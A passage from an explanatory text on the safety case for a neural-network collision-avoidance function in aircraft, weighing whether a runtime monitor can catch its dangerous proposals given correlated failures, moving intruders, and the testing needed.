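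The first objection is that the learned function and its monitor may not fail independently. Suppose one in every hundred dangerous proposals comes from a false intruder position that the monitor also uses. The monitor will miss all of these, and the aircraft will fly a dangerous manoeuvre about once in 100,000, a hundred times the limit. Separate sensors would help, but the function and the monitor may still both assume that the intruder will fly straight.

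A monitor for traffic is also hard to keep simple, because it faces the same problems with moving intruders and third aircraft as the safety filters described earlier. If it allows for every possible intruder manoeuvre, it will override the network so often that the network serves little purpose. It may also let through unnecessary manoeuvres that are safe but disrupt other traffic. Christensen and colleagues cite a review of certification methods which concluded that runtime monitoring, like formal verification, meets only some of the objectives, and that no single method is sufficient at every level of criticality.

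The argument for the monitor is convincing when the hazard is stationary, such as terrain or a map boundary. For other aircraft, a monitor good enough for the safety case to rely on would itself have to be a collision avoidance system, such as the ACAS Xu table. The network could still be useful by resolving conflicts earlier or with smaller detours, so that the monitor seldom had to act.

Even then, the company would still need to know how the network behaves. A network that kept learning might come to depend on the monitor, as some of Hamilton and colleagues' agents did on their filters. If it then made dangerous proposals once in ten manoeuvres instead of once in 1,000, the same monitor would let through a hundred times as many. To make the safety case independent of the network, the company would have to assume that every proposal might be dangerous. The monitor could then miss only one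 in 10 million, and the monitor itself would need the 30 million tests.
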